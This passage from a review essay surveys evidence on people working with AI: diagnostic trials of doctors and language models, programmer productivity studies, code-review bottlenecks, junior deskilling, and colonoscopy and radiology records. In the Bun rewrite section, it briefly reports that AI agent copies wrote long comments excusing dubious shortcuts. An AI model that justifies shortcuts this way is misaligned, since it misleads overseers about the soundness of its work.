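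*Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review from October 2026, cautions against drawing strong conclusions from the diagnosis trial. The margin of error ran from a 4-point loss to an 8-point gain, and the comparison with GPT-4 alone was exploratory. In a separate trial, 92 doctors decided how to manage patients in five written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it and took about two minutes longer per case. There may be more room for doctors and AI to contribute different things when choosing a treatment than when finding the one correct diagnosis, though the two trials also scored answers differently.

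Doctors who know how to use AI might get more out of it. The Lahore University of Management Sciences in Pakistan reports a trial, run from December 2024 to May 2025, in which 58 licensed doctors diagnosed cases. Those with GPT-4o scored 71 percent and those with conventional resources scored 43 percent. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, an earlier account of the trial, reports that all of the doctors first had training in AI, including in the limits of language models.

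The trial in Pakistan found a gain of 28 points, compared with 2 in the earlier trial, but it cannot show what the training added. Both groups in Pakistan had the training, so the trial measures what access to AI does for trained doctors. The Pakistani doctors also had a newer model and started from a much lower score, which left far more room to improve. To test the training itself, researchers would have to give the same AI to trained and untrained doctors.

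The format of the AI's advice also had a large effect on doctors' accuracy in a 2026 radiology experiment, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Across all the formats, doctors with AI advice outperformed doctors without it. Those who received the model's standard answer did 5 points better than doctors without AI, and those who received a list of possible diagnoses did 2.5 points better, though neither difference was statistically significant on its own. A hospital could therefore lose most of the benefit of a good model by choosing a bad display, or gain a lot by changing the display without retraining anybody.

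Bad AI advice can make doctors' diagnoses worse than no advice would. Yao cites a 2021 study by Jussupow and colleagues in which wrong AI suggestions led both novice doctors and experienced radiologists to make more wrong diagnoses. Many had failed to monitor their own reasoning or the system. In a later study by other researchers, doctors thought more critically when an AI disagreed with them and more superficially when it agreed. This suggests that doctors are least likely to catch an AI's mistake when they have made the same one themselves.

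People may also be worse than AI at deciding when to ask for help. Fügener and colleagues, whose research Yao also summarises, found that AI was good at choosing which tasks to pass to a person, while people misjudged what they knew and delegated badly. If this holds in hospitals, the best arrangement might be for the AI to read every scan and refer the doubtful ones to a doctor. That doctor would need deep expertise in difficult scans but very little skill in directing an AI. Doctors would then do much less of the work than most people who talk about combining humans and AI have in mind.

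### AI against doctors in 2026

The 2026 results for AI working alone are strong. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston tested an OpenAI reasoning model on real patients' records, including some from the hospital's emergency department. The Public's Radio's *In real world test an AI model did better than ER doctors* reports that the model often did better than doctors and the older GPT-4. The model was right or nearly right in 67 percent of the emergency cases, compared with 55 percent for the doctors, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026).

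In October, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study in the journal *Science* with a much bigger gap. Its system, MAI-DxO, does not receive all the facts of a case at the start. It has to ask questions, order tests and revise its diagnosis as the answers come in, as a doctor would. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives these results:

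| Cases | MAI-DxO | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% with reference materials, 22% without |
| More typical emergency department cases | 80% | 47% |

The study compares AI with doctors who didn't use it, so it can't show whether adding a doctor would improve on 83 percent. The doctors also worked alone, while a patient with a baffling illness would usually see several specialists. The cases were simulated, and the study did not test treatment or whether patients got better. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at Beth Israel, but it too will compare the system's assessments with those doctors make independently.

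Suppose doctors would have got 36 percent of the AI's failures right. Those cases would make up roughly 6 percent of the total, so always choosing correctly between the doctor and the AI would raise accuracy from 83 to about 89 percent. In practice, the cases the AI gets wrong are probably hard for doctors too, and nobody would know in advance whom to believe. A doctor who corrected one in ten of the AI's errors would raise accuracy only by spoiling fewer than about one in fifty of its correct answers. However, this rough calculation ignores the possibility that a doctor and an AI who discuss a case might reach a diagnosis that neither would have found alone.

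*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper on MAI-DxO, reports that doctors also helped design how the system directs a language model through a case. By itself, OpenAI's o3 was right 78.6 percent of the time, with tests costing an estimated $7,850 per case. With MAI-DxO directing it, o3 reached 85.5 percent at a slightly lower cost, or 79.9 percent for $2,397. Across models from several companies, the system added 11 points on average. That is more than the 6.5 points that GPT-4 added to doctors' scores in the trial of treatment decisions, though the tasks are too different for an exact comparison. Doctors supplied their knowledge once, during the design, so the gain does not require a doctor with the same knowledge for every patient.

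These trials weaken the forecast insofar as it relies on doctors making diagnosis more accurate. They provide much less evidence about the rest of a doctor's job. Somebody still has to examine the patient, notice what is missing from the record and explain the options to the family. Whoever prepares a written case has usually done the first two already.

### Programmers with and without AI

Experiments with programmers rarely include AI working alone. Most were designed when an assistant could only suggest the next few lines of code, so researchers compared programmers with and without one.

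In an early experiment, published in 2023, Peng and colleagues found that programmers with GitHub Copilot finished a task 55.8 percent faster. Cui and colleagues later ran three field experiments at large companies, which Shen and Tamkin describe in their review of earlier research. Output rose by about 26 percent, and less experienced programmers gained the most. Both studies tested an early assistant that completed code as people typed, so their results are now mainly of historical interest.

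METR found the opposite in the first half of 2025. It studied 16 experienced open-source programmers on 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for years, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They took 19 percent longer with AI, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. Because they already knew their projects well, AI could help them less than it would have helped a newcomer. Their misjudgment also shows why professionals' impressions are poor evidence that they have found a good way to work with AI.

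METR's later trial became unreliable partly because programmers avoided working without AI. The best experimental evidence on experienced programmers therefore involves models that are well over a year old, and repeating the trial with newer models no longer works very well.

The Trio experiment gives some evidence of how AI performs alone, though it wasn't designed to. GPT-4o could write correct code for both tasks, so the four people who delegated everything to it mostly passed on instructions and pasted in the results, adding little to the code and learning little from it. However, both tasks were small and precisely described. The Remote Labor Index tests AI alone on full freelance projects, but it has no comparison group of professionals using the same AI.

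A better experiment would give the same projects to coding agents alone and to programmers supervising those agents, and record how long the programmers spent. Clients would judge the results without knowing which were supervised. Most employers would pay for an hour of supervision that raised the success rate from 40 to 80 percent, but if it raised the rate from 95 to 96 percent, they would probably keep supervisors only for software that could do serious damage.

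### Repeating the same trial with each new model

The result of an experiment on people working with AI depends on the model tested. Yao mentions an experiment in which consultants using GPT-4 were 19 percent less likely to solve a problem beyond its abilities. A better model might solve that problem easily, and the same consultants would then seem wise to trust it, without having learned anything or changed their habits.

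The best way to deal with this would be to run one design again and again as models improve. It would need three conditions, with doctors alone, doctors with AI and AI alone all working on comparable cases. These invented scores show what such a series could reveal:

| | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Doctors with AI | 75% | 84% | 88% |
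| AI alone | 65% | 80% | 90% |
| What AI adds to doctors | 15 points | 24 points | 28 points |
| What doctors add to AI | 10 points | 4 points | −2 points |

The last row shows the doctors' contribution disappearing over the period, although comparing only the first two rows suggests that doctors and AI were becoming a steadily better team. Many published trials report only that comparison, so they seem to support a lasting combination more than they really do. In a settled mix, the last row would stay clearly above zero from one model to the next.

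The existing trials don't form such a series, because the cases, the scoring and the doctors were all different. Doctors without AI scored 74 percent in the 2024 trial, 43 percent in Pakistan and 36 percent on Microsoft's hardest cases, but these differences don't mean that doctors are getting worse.

Some researchers have used parts of the design. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* tested an AI alone, 42 orthopaedic doctors alone and the same doctors with the AI's suggestions, using the same 40 diseases. The doctors saw each case a second time when they received the suggestions, so part of any improvement might come from thinking again. Adding a group of doctors who took a second look without AI would solve this problem.

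*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a summer 2025 trial by the Lahore researchers, tested misplaced trust by giving some doctors error-free AI advice and others advice with planted errors. The trial's registration, *Automation Bias in Physician LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, specifies six cases and errors that are subtle but that a trained doctor should be able to spot. The difference in accuracy between the groups measures how readily doctors accept wrong advice. A planned follow-up, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, will switch to ChatGPT-5.1 and test whether prompts about the model's accuracy make doctors more careful. Because the researchers plant the errors themselves, they could keep them equally hard to spot as models change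 and find out whether doctors are becoming more trusting.

Experiments on learning depend less on how capable the model is. Liu and colleagues gave their assistant the solution to every problem in advance, so a more capable model would have made almost no difference to the answers people saw. A tool that withheld the answers might have made a large difference. Their result could therefore still hold after several generations of AI, provided companies keep selling assistants that answer immediately.

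The people in these trials will change as well, so a repeated trial should include some doctors who trained with a language model from the start. They could score lower than earlier participants without AI and higher with it. Each repeat would also need new cases, since the old ones may be in a model's training data.

The results also have to be published while people still use the model tested. The Harvard study appeared in the spring of 2026 but tested OpenAI's o1, which came out in 2024. A hospital that wanted to know whether its own AI system helped its doctors would have to run a small version of the trial itself and repeat it before each upgrade.

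## Records from software work

Most experiments on programmers last an hour or an afternoon. Company records and public code archives follow thousands of programmers for years while the tools change, so they show better which parts of the job people still do. They are weaker evidence of AI's effects, because programmers mostly choose when to start using it and how heavily.

### From accepting lines to directing agents

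In June 2022 GitHub launched Copilot, the first widely used tool that suggests lines of code as a programmer types. In 2023 most programmers who used AI accepted or rejected suggestions of this kind. Chatbots let programmers ask for a whole function or an explanation of an error, though at first they had to copy code between two windows. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, give dates for the later tools. Copilot and Cursor put the chat window inside the code editor in September 2023. Coding agents followed in early 2025, and these worked while the programmer watched and approved. In May 2025 GitHub introduced an agent that works on a remote computer without being watched. A programmer assigns it a task, and it returns a pull request, which is a proposed change that others can inspect before it joins the main program.

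| Way of working | Tools available from | Typical advice | Time until the next tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting suggested lines | June 2022 | Write a clear comment first and keep related files open | 15 months |
| Asking for whole functions in the editor | September 2023 | Ask for one function at a time and paste in any error message | 17 months |
| Watching an agent work | February 2025 | Ask for a plan first and approve each step | 3 months |
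| Handing a task to an agent and reviewing the result | May 2025 | Write a precise task, supply tests and run several agents at once | Still in use in late 2026 |

The last column is only a rough guide, because nobody seems to have measured how long programmers followed each set of advice. New tools can take a while to catch on. Devin, which its maker called the first AI software engineer, was announced in March 2024, according to *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026). Most programmers didn't work with agents until well after that. Programmers also kept using older tools alongside newer ones.

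*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses usage logs from one software company. The logs for Cursor begin in February 2025. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, arrived that July and quickly became the main tool, and the company dropped Cursor in February 2026. Habits specific to one tool therefore seem to last about a year.

Some of the advice on coding with AI stayed useful as the tools changed. Programmers were breaking work into small pieces and writing tests long before AI, and both habits became more useful with agents. But knowing which files to keep open stopped mattering once agents could search a project themselves.

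### How much of the code AI writes

Anthropic reports some of the highest figures for AI-written code. In the filing for its stock-market listing, it said that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September 2026 (LeMagIT, *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude*, 2026). Its engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing code line by line. According to The Decoder, Claude's share of the code going into Anthropic's products rose from the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025 to more than 80 percent by mid-2026.

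These percentages depend on which code Anthropic counts. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, put the company-wide share at "pretty much 100%". Months later, Anthropic's figure for production code was "more than 80 percent", and its leaders' estimate passed 90 percent only when they included scripts and experiments. Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it has a reason to prefer the broader definition.

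Other records of AI use vary even more. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests the company labelled AI-written rose from almost nothing to about 90 percent by April 2026. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found traces of AI in 17 percent of pull requests in public projects from AI developers. This figure is a minimum, because much AI use leaves no trace.

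AI's share of the code is also much larger than its share of the decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do and 20 percent of those about how to do it. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 percent over those seven months, so the mix of tasks in agent-based work was changing quickly.

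A background in programming made little difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded 34 percent of the time and people in other jobs 29 percent, by a strict measure that requires evidence such as passing tests. Knowing the subject mattered more. Apparent novices at the task succeeded in 15 percent of all sessions, compared with 28 to 33 percent for people with at least intermediate knowledge. When something went wrong, 19 percent of novices' sessions ended in failure with no code written, compared with 5 to 7 percent of other people's. This fits the case of Maya, who knew accounting but not programming.

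If these results hold up, people working with AI may need competence in the subject but not mastery, since experts did only slightly better than intermediate users. But Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts. One sign of expertise was that the user corrected Claude more than Claude corrected the user, so a session that went well could have made its user look more expert. The analysis also excludes agents that run without a person in the conversation, where people probably make fewer decisions.

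### The company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a target of doubling their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. He and his colleagues tracked 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

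AI probably accounts for much of the increase in output, but not necessarily all of it. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, allowing for changes among colleagues in the same months, and estimated that AI multiplied output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase reached everyone at once, so it could have come from better AI models or from something else that changed across the company. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output and the lightest gained nothing, though productive people may use AI more.

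The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers weren't splitting one change into several, the easiest way to cheat on a target like this. Output rose by 44 percent in projects that the company had started since 2022, and by a statistically insignificant 12 percent in older ones, perhaps because people still had to supply knowledge of the old code that was never written down.

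The company could not review code as fast as it produced it. The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold.

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| An AI system reviewed it | 19% | 84% |

By these figures, people reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, but the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, and approved roughly twice as many changes without comment.

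The norm that a second engineer reads every change therefore weakened considerably at this company in about a year. The share of changes that programmers later had to undo fell slightly, so there is no obvious sign of harm. But that measure would not detect slower damage, such as code that nobody understands well enough to modify safely. He and colleagues also regard the company as an unusually favourable case, because it did not limit spending on AI tools.

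In the public projects that *Comprehension Audits* covers, people reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests without traces of AI, and typically about 8 percentage points fewer of those with traces. The gap disappears when each contributor counts equally, so a few prolific people probably account for it. Among "fleet operators", who run groups of agents, the review rate fell below 30 percent. Colleagues had reviewed only about half of these operators' work in early 2024, before they had agents, so AI does not explain all the difference.

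Human review is a bottleneck at other companies too. Farrag (2026), in *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox*, cites data on more than 10,000 developers in which merged pull requests rose by 98 percent and review time by 91 percent, while the organisations delivered software no faster. The Next Web reports in *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* that human review has also become the bottleneck inside Anthropic.

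### Why releases lag behind code

Demirer and colleagues studied what happens after review. They matched more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the website where much of the world's code is stored, with similar developers from a year earlier. The table shows their estimates for developers who adopted all three kinds of tool in the study: autocomplete, agents that work while the programmer watches, and agents that work alone. A commit is a saved bundle of changes, and a release is a version of the software packaged for people to use.

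| Measure of output | Level after adoption, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits therefore rose by 180 percent but releases by only 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. They estimate that extra code is a poor substitute for that effort. If the human effort stays fixed, the model gives the gain at the next stage as:

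gain = [θ × A^(−3) + (1 − θ)]^(−1/3)

A is the factor by which the earlier stage's output grows, and θ is how strongly the next stage initially depends on that output. If θ is 0.5, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21 percent, and multiplying the code by ten raises it by 26 percent. Even an infinite amount of code would raise it by only 26 percent, because people would have no more time to check and combine the code.

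On this account, people still have to judge whether a change is right, fit it with other changes and decide when the product is ready. These tasks are close to the deciding and delivering that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to last. However, scarce human skill can't explain the whole gap between code and releases. AI may write ten lines where a person would have written three, and developers may put more into each release instead of releasing more often. Some people also start projects with AI that they never meant to finish.

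Customers are also a bottleneck, because faster code review doesn't give them more time to try apps. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in four large app marketplaces, but no increase in how much people used new apps in the first three months after launch.

The bottleneck has also moved as tools have improved. Autocomplete helped only with writing lines of code. Agents that programmers supervise can change several files and help prepare pull requests, and agents that work alone produce the pull requests. Demirer told MIT Sloan that AI can also ease bottlenecks at later stages, as long as those stages don't depend on technical or institutional knowledge. That would leave people with work that depends on knowing their organisation, such as why a particular customer can't accept a change.

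### One engineer and 64 agents

Bun is a program for running and building JavaScript software. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version by hand in a year, in the programming language Zig. Zig programmers must manage the computer's memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so caused many of Bun's crashes. Rust, another language, rejects much of the code with such mistakes before it can run. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated all 535,496 lines of Bun's Zig code into Rust in 11 days in May 2026, with about 64 copies of Claude working at once at the peak.

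Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust. Claude turned the discussion into a written guide, which Sumner read through. They tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each file, one copy of Claude translated the code, two others looked for faults, and another corrected them.

About two minutes into the full run, the copies began interfering with each other's work, so Sumner had Claude change the instructions to ban the commands responsible. Later, some copies wrote long comments to excuse dubious shortcuts, and Sumner told the reviewing copies to reject any shortcut that needed a paragraph to justify it. For most of the 11 days, Sumner read the output for signs of trouble and corrected the process instead of the code. At the end, Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running, tried the program and merged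 the result.

The AI work would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. The rewrite introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, one kind of check in Zig always runs the code inside it, while the Rust version skips that code in the finished program.

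Sumner wrote hardly any code, but it still took an expert programmer to decide that a literal translation was safer than a redesign, and to notice when an excuse in a comment was unsound. Sumner also knew Bun better than anyone, and nobody has tested whether an engineer new to the project could have done nearly as well with the same test suite.

The project also suited AI unusually well. Bun already had a test suite that makes more than a million checks and works whatever language Bun is written in, and the old program's behavior determined most of what the new one should do. Few software projects start with such an exact description of success. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, and had early access to Claude Fable 5. Willison (2026), a programmer, provides some outside confirmation that the new version of Bun works, having found signs that a personal copy of Claude Code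 was already running on it.

Mitchell Hashimoto, a co-founder of the software company HashiCorp, thinks the rewrite shows that programming languages increasingly do not lock projects in as they used to. In a comment that Willison (2026) reproduced, he calls even Rust "expendable". This weakens the comparison with compilers, because that comparison relied on languages changing slowly. If a team can change languages in two weeks, knowledge of one language may become less fundamental to the profession and lose value, as skill with Flash did.

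### The shortage of beginners

Sumner had years of experience from before coding agents, which the next generation may find harder to get. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. They found that by July 2025, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20 percent from its peak in late 2022, while employment of older developers had grown.

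Interest rates are an obvious rival explanation. They rose steeply from March 2022, just after technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. A US tax change that took effect in 2022 also made software development more expensive by requiring companies to spread the deduction for it over several years. Yu and Moon (2026) note in *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* that prospects in entry-level jobs exposed to AI were already weakening in early 2022, before ChatGPT.

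Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to rule out such causes by comparing workers within the same firm. If high interest rates made a firm cut jobs of every kind, the comparison would remove that effect. Employment of young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI still fell 13 percent relative to those in the least exposed jobs. A November 2025 revision of the paper raised the figure to 16 percent.

That is fairly good evidence that the cause was more specific than a general slowdown, but it does not fully rule out interest rates. Hiring a beginner is an investment, as it was with new weavers at Lowell, and firms invest less when borrowing is expensive. They might cut junior programmers more than junior staff in other jobs if programmers take longer to train. Grouping workers by age also exaggerates the effect of a hiring freeze, because everyone in the 22-to-25 group ages out of it within four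 years. If firms stopped hiring for any reason, this group would shrink quickly while the older groups grew.

The timing also fits poorly with the AI explanation, because most of the fall happened before coding agents were common, when AI was suggesting lines and answering questions. Employers may have stopped hiring early because they expected AI to improve, or AI may account for only part of the fall. Payroll data from 2026 would be better evidence of the effect of agents, because by then agents could do many of the tasks that firms used to give beginners.

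### How juniors learn to check AI's work

In South Korea in March 2026, Yu and Moon interviewed eight students and recent graduates and six engineers with at least six years' experience. They conclude that small bug fixes and routine features, which beginners once learned from, now go to senior engineers working with AI. Juniors no longer go through the struggle that taught earlier programmers, and heavy use of AI at university makes it hard for any one student to opt out. Seniors and juniors also see the situation differently, which makes either group less likely to fix the problem alone.

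For *Verification-Conditioned Use*, Bastos and Ribeiro (2026) interviewed 13 working interns and junior developers in Brazil. Their decision to use AI most often depended on whether they could check the result, not on the deadline or the difficulty of the task. One junior engineer said, "I only use AI for things I already know how to do".

This rule is sensible, but a junior who follows it can hand over more work to AI only after learning to do more work without it, and the Korean interviews suggest that such work is getting scarce. Bastos and Ribeiro describe a similar paradox, in which shallow learning with AI makes it harder to develop the judgement that employers have begun to demand. The trial with 52 programmers also suggests this, since those who had used AI fell furthest behind the others on questions about finding errors.

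The Brazilian juniors said they were learning to check AI-written code by reviewing it before accepting it, asking the AI for explanations, refusing to use code they did not understand and setting aside time to practise without AI. The interviews can't show how well these individual habits work. Some participants may also see themselves too favourably, because Bastos and Ribeiro found that juniors tended to deny that they personally depended on AI.

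Both studies are small and recruited participants mainly through personal contacts. The Korean juniors had not yet started work as engineers, so they could not describe what happens in a company that trains beginners well. The Brazilian study left out people who never found a job. The interviews help explain how the supply of experts might run out, but they can't show how often this is happening.

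### Reviewing and directing

Reviewing and directing, often described together as the programmer's new role, are changing at different speeds. Having people read each change looks like a temporary stage. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI reviewed more changes than people did within months of the new target. In the Bun rewrite, AI did nearly all the line-by-line review. Anthropic now has Claude read every proposed change to its code, and estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. It would have missed the rest, so human reviewers still have bugs to find, but programmers who train mainly to read AI's code may be preparing for a shrinking task.

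Directing has held up better. In Anthropic's sessions, people still made most of the decisions about what to do, and Sumner's main contribution was to set the goal and decide what evidence would be good enough. Skill in directing may also carry over between models. In He and colleagues' data, developers who had used AI more kept producing more through three major model releases, and AI users did not pull further ahead of non-users after any of them. This is consistent with experience mattering more than the latest model. But few developers were still working without AI by then, so the estimates are imprecise, and the causation could run the other way.

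But the work of directing AI is itself changing. In November 2025, Gröpler, Klepke and colleagues predicted in *The Future of Generative AI in Software Engineering* that developers would move from writing code to breaking up complex tasks for AI and checking the results. They thought many of today's development activities could become obsolete once the tools were reliable enough. Six months later, Sumner was designing loops that handed out tasks and checked the results automatically, and stepping in mainly when a loop went wrong.

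Reviewing and directing agents therefore looks more like another stage than a settled role. Programmers will probably keep deciding what software should do for some time, and that part of the job has changed least since before AI. But most of them have worked with agents for less than two years, which is about how long they had been asking chatbots to write functions when agents began to replace that practice.

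## Records from medical practice

Long before they had AI, clinics counted how often doctors found growths or missed cancers, so medicine has better records of individual skill than software development does. The best-known sign that AI might weaken a professional skill comes from such records.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates tend to prevent more cancers.

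*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared this rate before and after four Polish centres started using AI in late 2021. The software draws a box on the screen around anything that looks like a growth. Because the centres were taking part in a randomised trial, it switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the doctors kept working both with and without it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 28 years' experience on average.

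In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent). In the three months afterwards, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients (22.4 percent) on days without AI and 186 of 734 (25.3 percent) on days with it. Unaided detection therefore fell by 6 percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5. At their old rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the patients they examined without AI.

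Poland also suspended its bowel cancer screening programme that winter, on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, even though Budzyń and colleagues left out the first 100 at each centre after it began using AI. The doctors may simply have been more rushed, but nobody can check this because the data did not include how long they spent inspecting each bowel.

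The patients also differed. Budzyń and colleagues point out that the later group included more men and more sedated patients, which should have raised the detection rate. But sedation made hardly any difference in their data. The later patients were also slightly younger, and doctors found adenomas in 36 percent of patients aged 60 or over but only 15 percent of younger ones. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the estimated effect of AI, so those two differences probably don't explain the fall. Other differences might explain it, since the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients.

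The rate on days with AI is also odd. In randomised trials, this kind of software raises detection by about 8 points on average, so one would expect doctors using it to beat their old rate. Instead they fell slightly short of it, though the difference could be due to chance. A heavier workload could explain this, because it would lower the rate with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that using AI on some days had weakened the doctors' performance on days without it. If the same thing happened in earlier trials, they exaggerated AI's benefit by comparing it with doctors who were performing below their usual standard.

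The fall was largest at the two centres that started with the highest rates, which can happen when unusually good results return to normal. Among the five female endoscopists the rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, while among the 14 men it fell by only 3 points, a drop that could be due to chance. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed, so doctors may mostly have missed less dangerous growths, although there were too few advanced ones to be sure.

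Even if AI caused the whole fall, three months of data can't show a permanent loss of skill. The doctors were still using AI on other days. They may have got used to waiting for the AI's box and paid less attention when it was missing. If so, they might recover within weeks of giving up the AI. To detect a permanent loss, researchers would have to take the AI away and keep measuring.

### Objections and later studies

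In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that the doctors may have been reallocating their skill. When a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and pay more attention to the rest, such as exposing every fold of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. On this view, the change is harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when AI fails or misleads them. The idea is plausible, but the Polish data don't show that the doctors got better at anything else.

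In another letter, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov worry more about trainees. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors using AI moved their eyes over less of the bowel lining, and they fear that beginners might never learn to search it systematically. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Yuichi Mori agree that researchers need to study trainees. They describe their work as "hypothesis-generating" and call for proper trials.

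Nobody seems to have repeated the Polish study exactly, but Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) did something similar in Norway. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, they followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The Norwegian figures below count colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so their levels are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

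| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4%, while still using AI on other days |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2%, after giving up AI |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3%, after giving up AI |

The experienced Norwegian doctors were about as good after they stopped using AI as before they started, and the data are precise enough to show that a fall as large as the Polish one is unlikely. AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Their apparent gain afterwards almost disappears once Pedersen and colleagues adjust for which doctors did the examinations, because the doctors who did the most examinations in the last phase mostly had higher rates from the start.

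Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies can both be right if AI makes doctors less attentive for as long as they use it but does no lasting damage. However, the Norwegian trial would have missed a decline in finding very small growths. Its less experienced doctors also had about a year and a half more practice by the last phase, which could have hidden some loss of skill, and three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase.

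A Japanese hospital provides a closer comparison because its doctors also switched between working with and without AI. The hospital installed AI in half its examination rooms and tracked adenoma detection for three years. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found that detection without AI did not decline, and that doctors who started with high detection rates improved.

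That result led Henry and East (2026) to raise a different objection in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*. Doctors at the Japanese hospital had found 31 invasive cancers without AI and only 16 with it, in equally large groups of patients. Henry and East suggest that the boxes draw attention to trivial growths at the expense of serious ones. The Japanese team answers in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) that the numbers are small and that the cancers averaged 2 centimetres across, large enough for doctors to see without AI. The team thinks the groups probably differed in ways nobody had measured. That seems more likely than doctors overlooking large tumours because of a box, but if Henry and East are right, the adenoma detection rate could stay high while doctors became worse at finding cancers.

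AI may even help beginners learn. Orzeszko and colleagues reported in 2025 that trainees who had started with AI did better on quality measures in their later colonoscopies. The colonoscopy evidence for a lasting loss of skill is weak overall. Performance may drop temporarily on days without AI, but this is unconfirmed.

### Radiology ten years after a famous prediction

Radiologists have worked with AI for longer than most doctors. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now", because AI would do better within five or perhaps ten years. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, separates the prediction about AI from the advice about training. The distinction is useful because AI can now read some kinds of image about as well as radiologists, but acting on the advice would have made the present shortage of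 radiologists worse.

The number of active radiologists in the US has grown by about 10 percent in ten years, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, and in May 2026 about 1,500 vacancies had been open for more than 60 days. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites an official projection that employment of radiologists will grow 5 percent between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3 percent for all occupations. Hinton has since said that his prediction about radiologists was only about analysing images, and he now expects them to work with AI.

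An ageing population needs more scans, and the US public insurance schemes pay for a scan to be read only if a licensed doctor does the final reading. Radiologists also advise other doctors, monitor patients and carry out some procedures themselves. This helps explain why there are still plenty of jobs for radiologists, but as with bookkeepers, the number of jobs is weak evidence of how their skills are changing.

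### One reader instead of two

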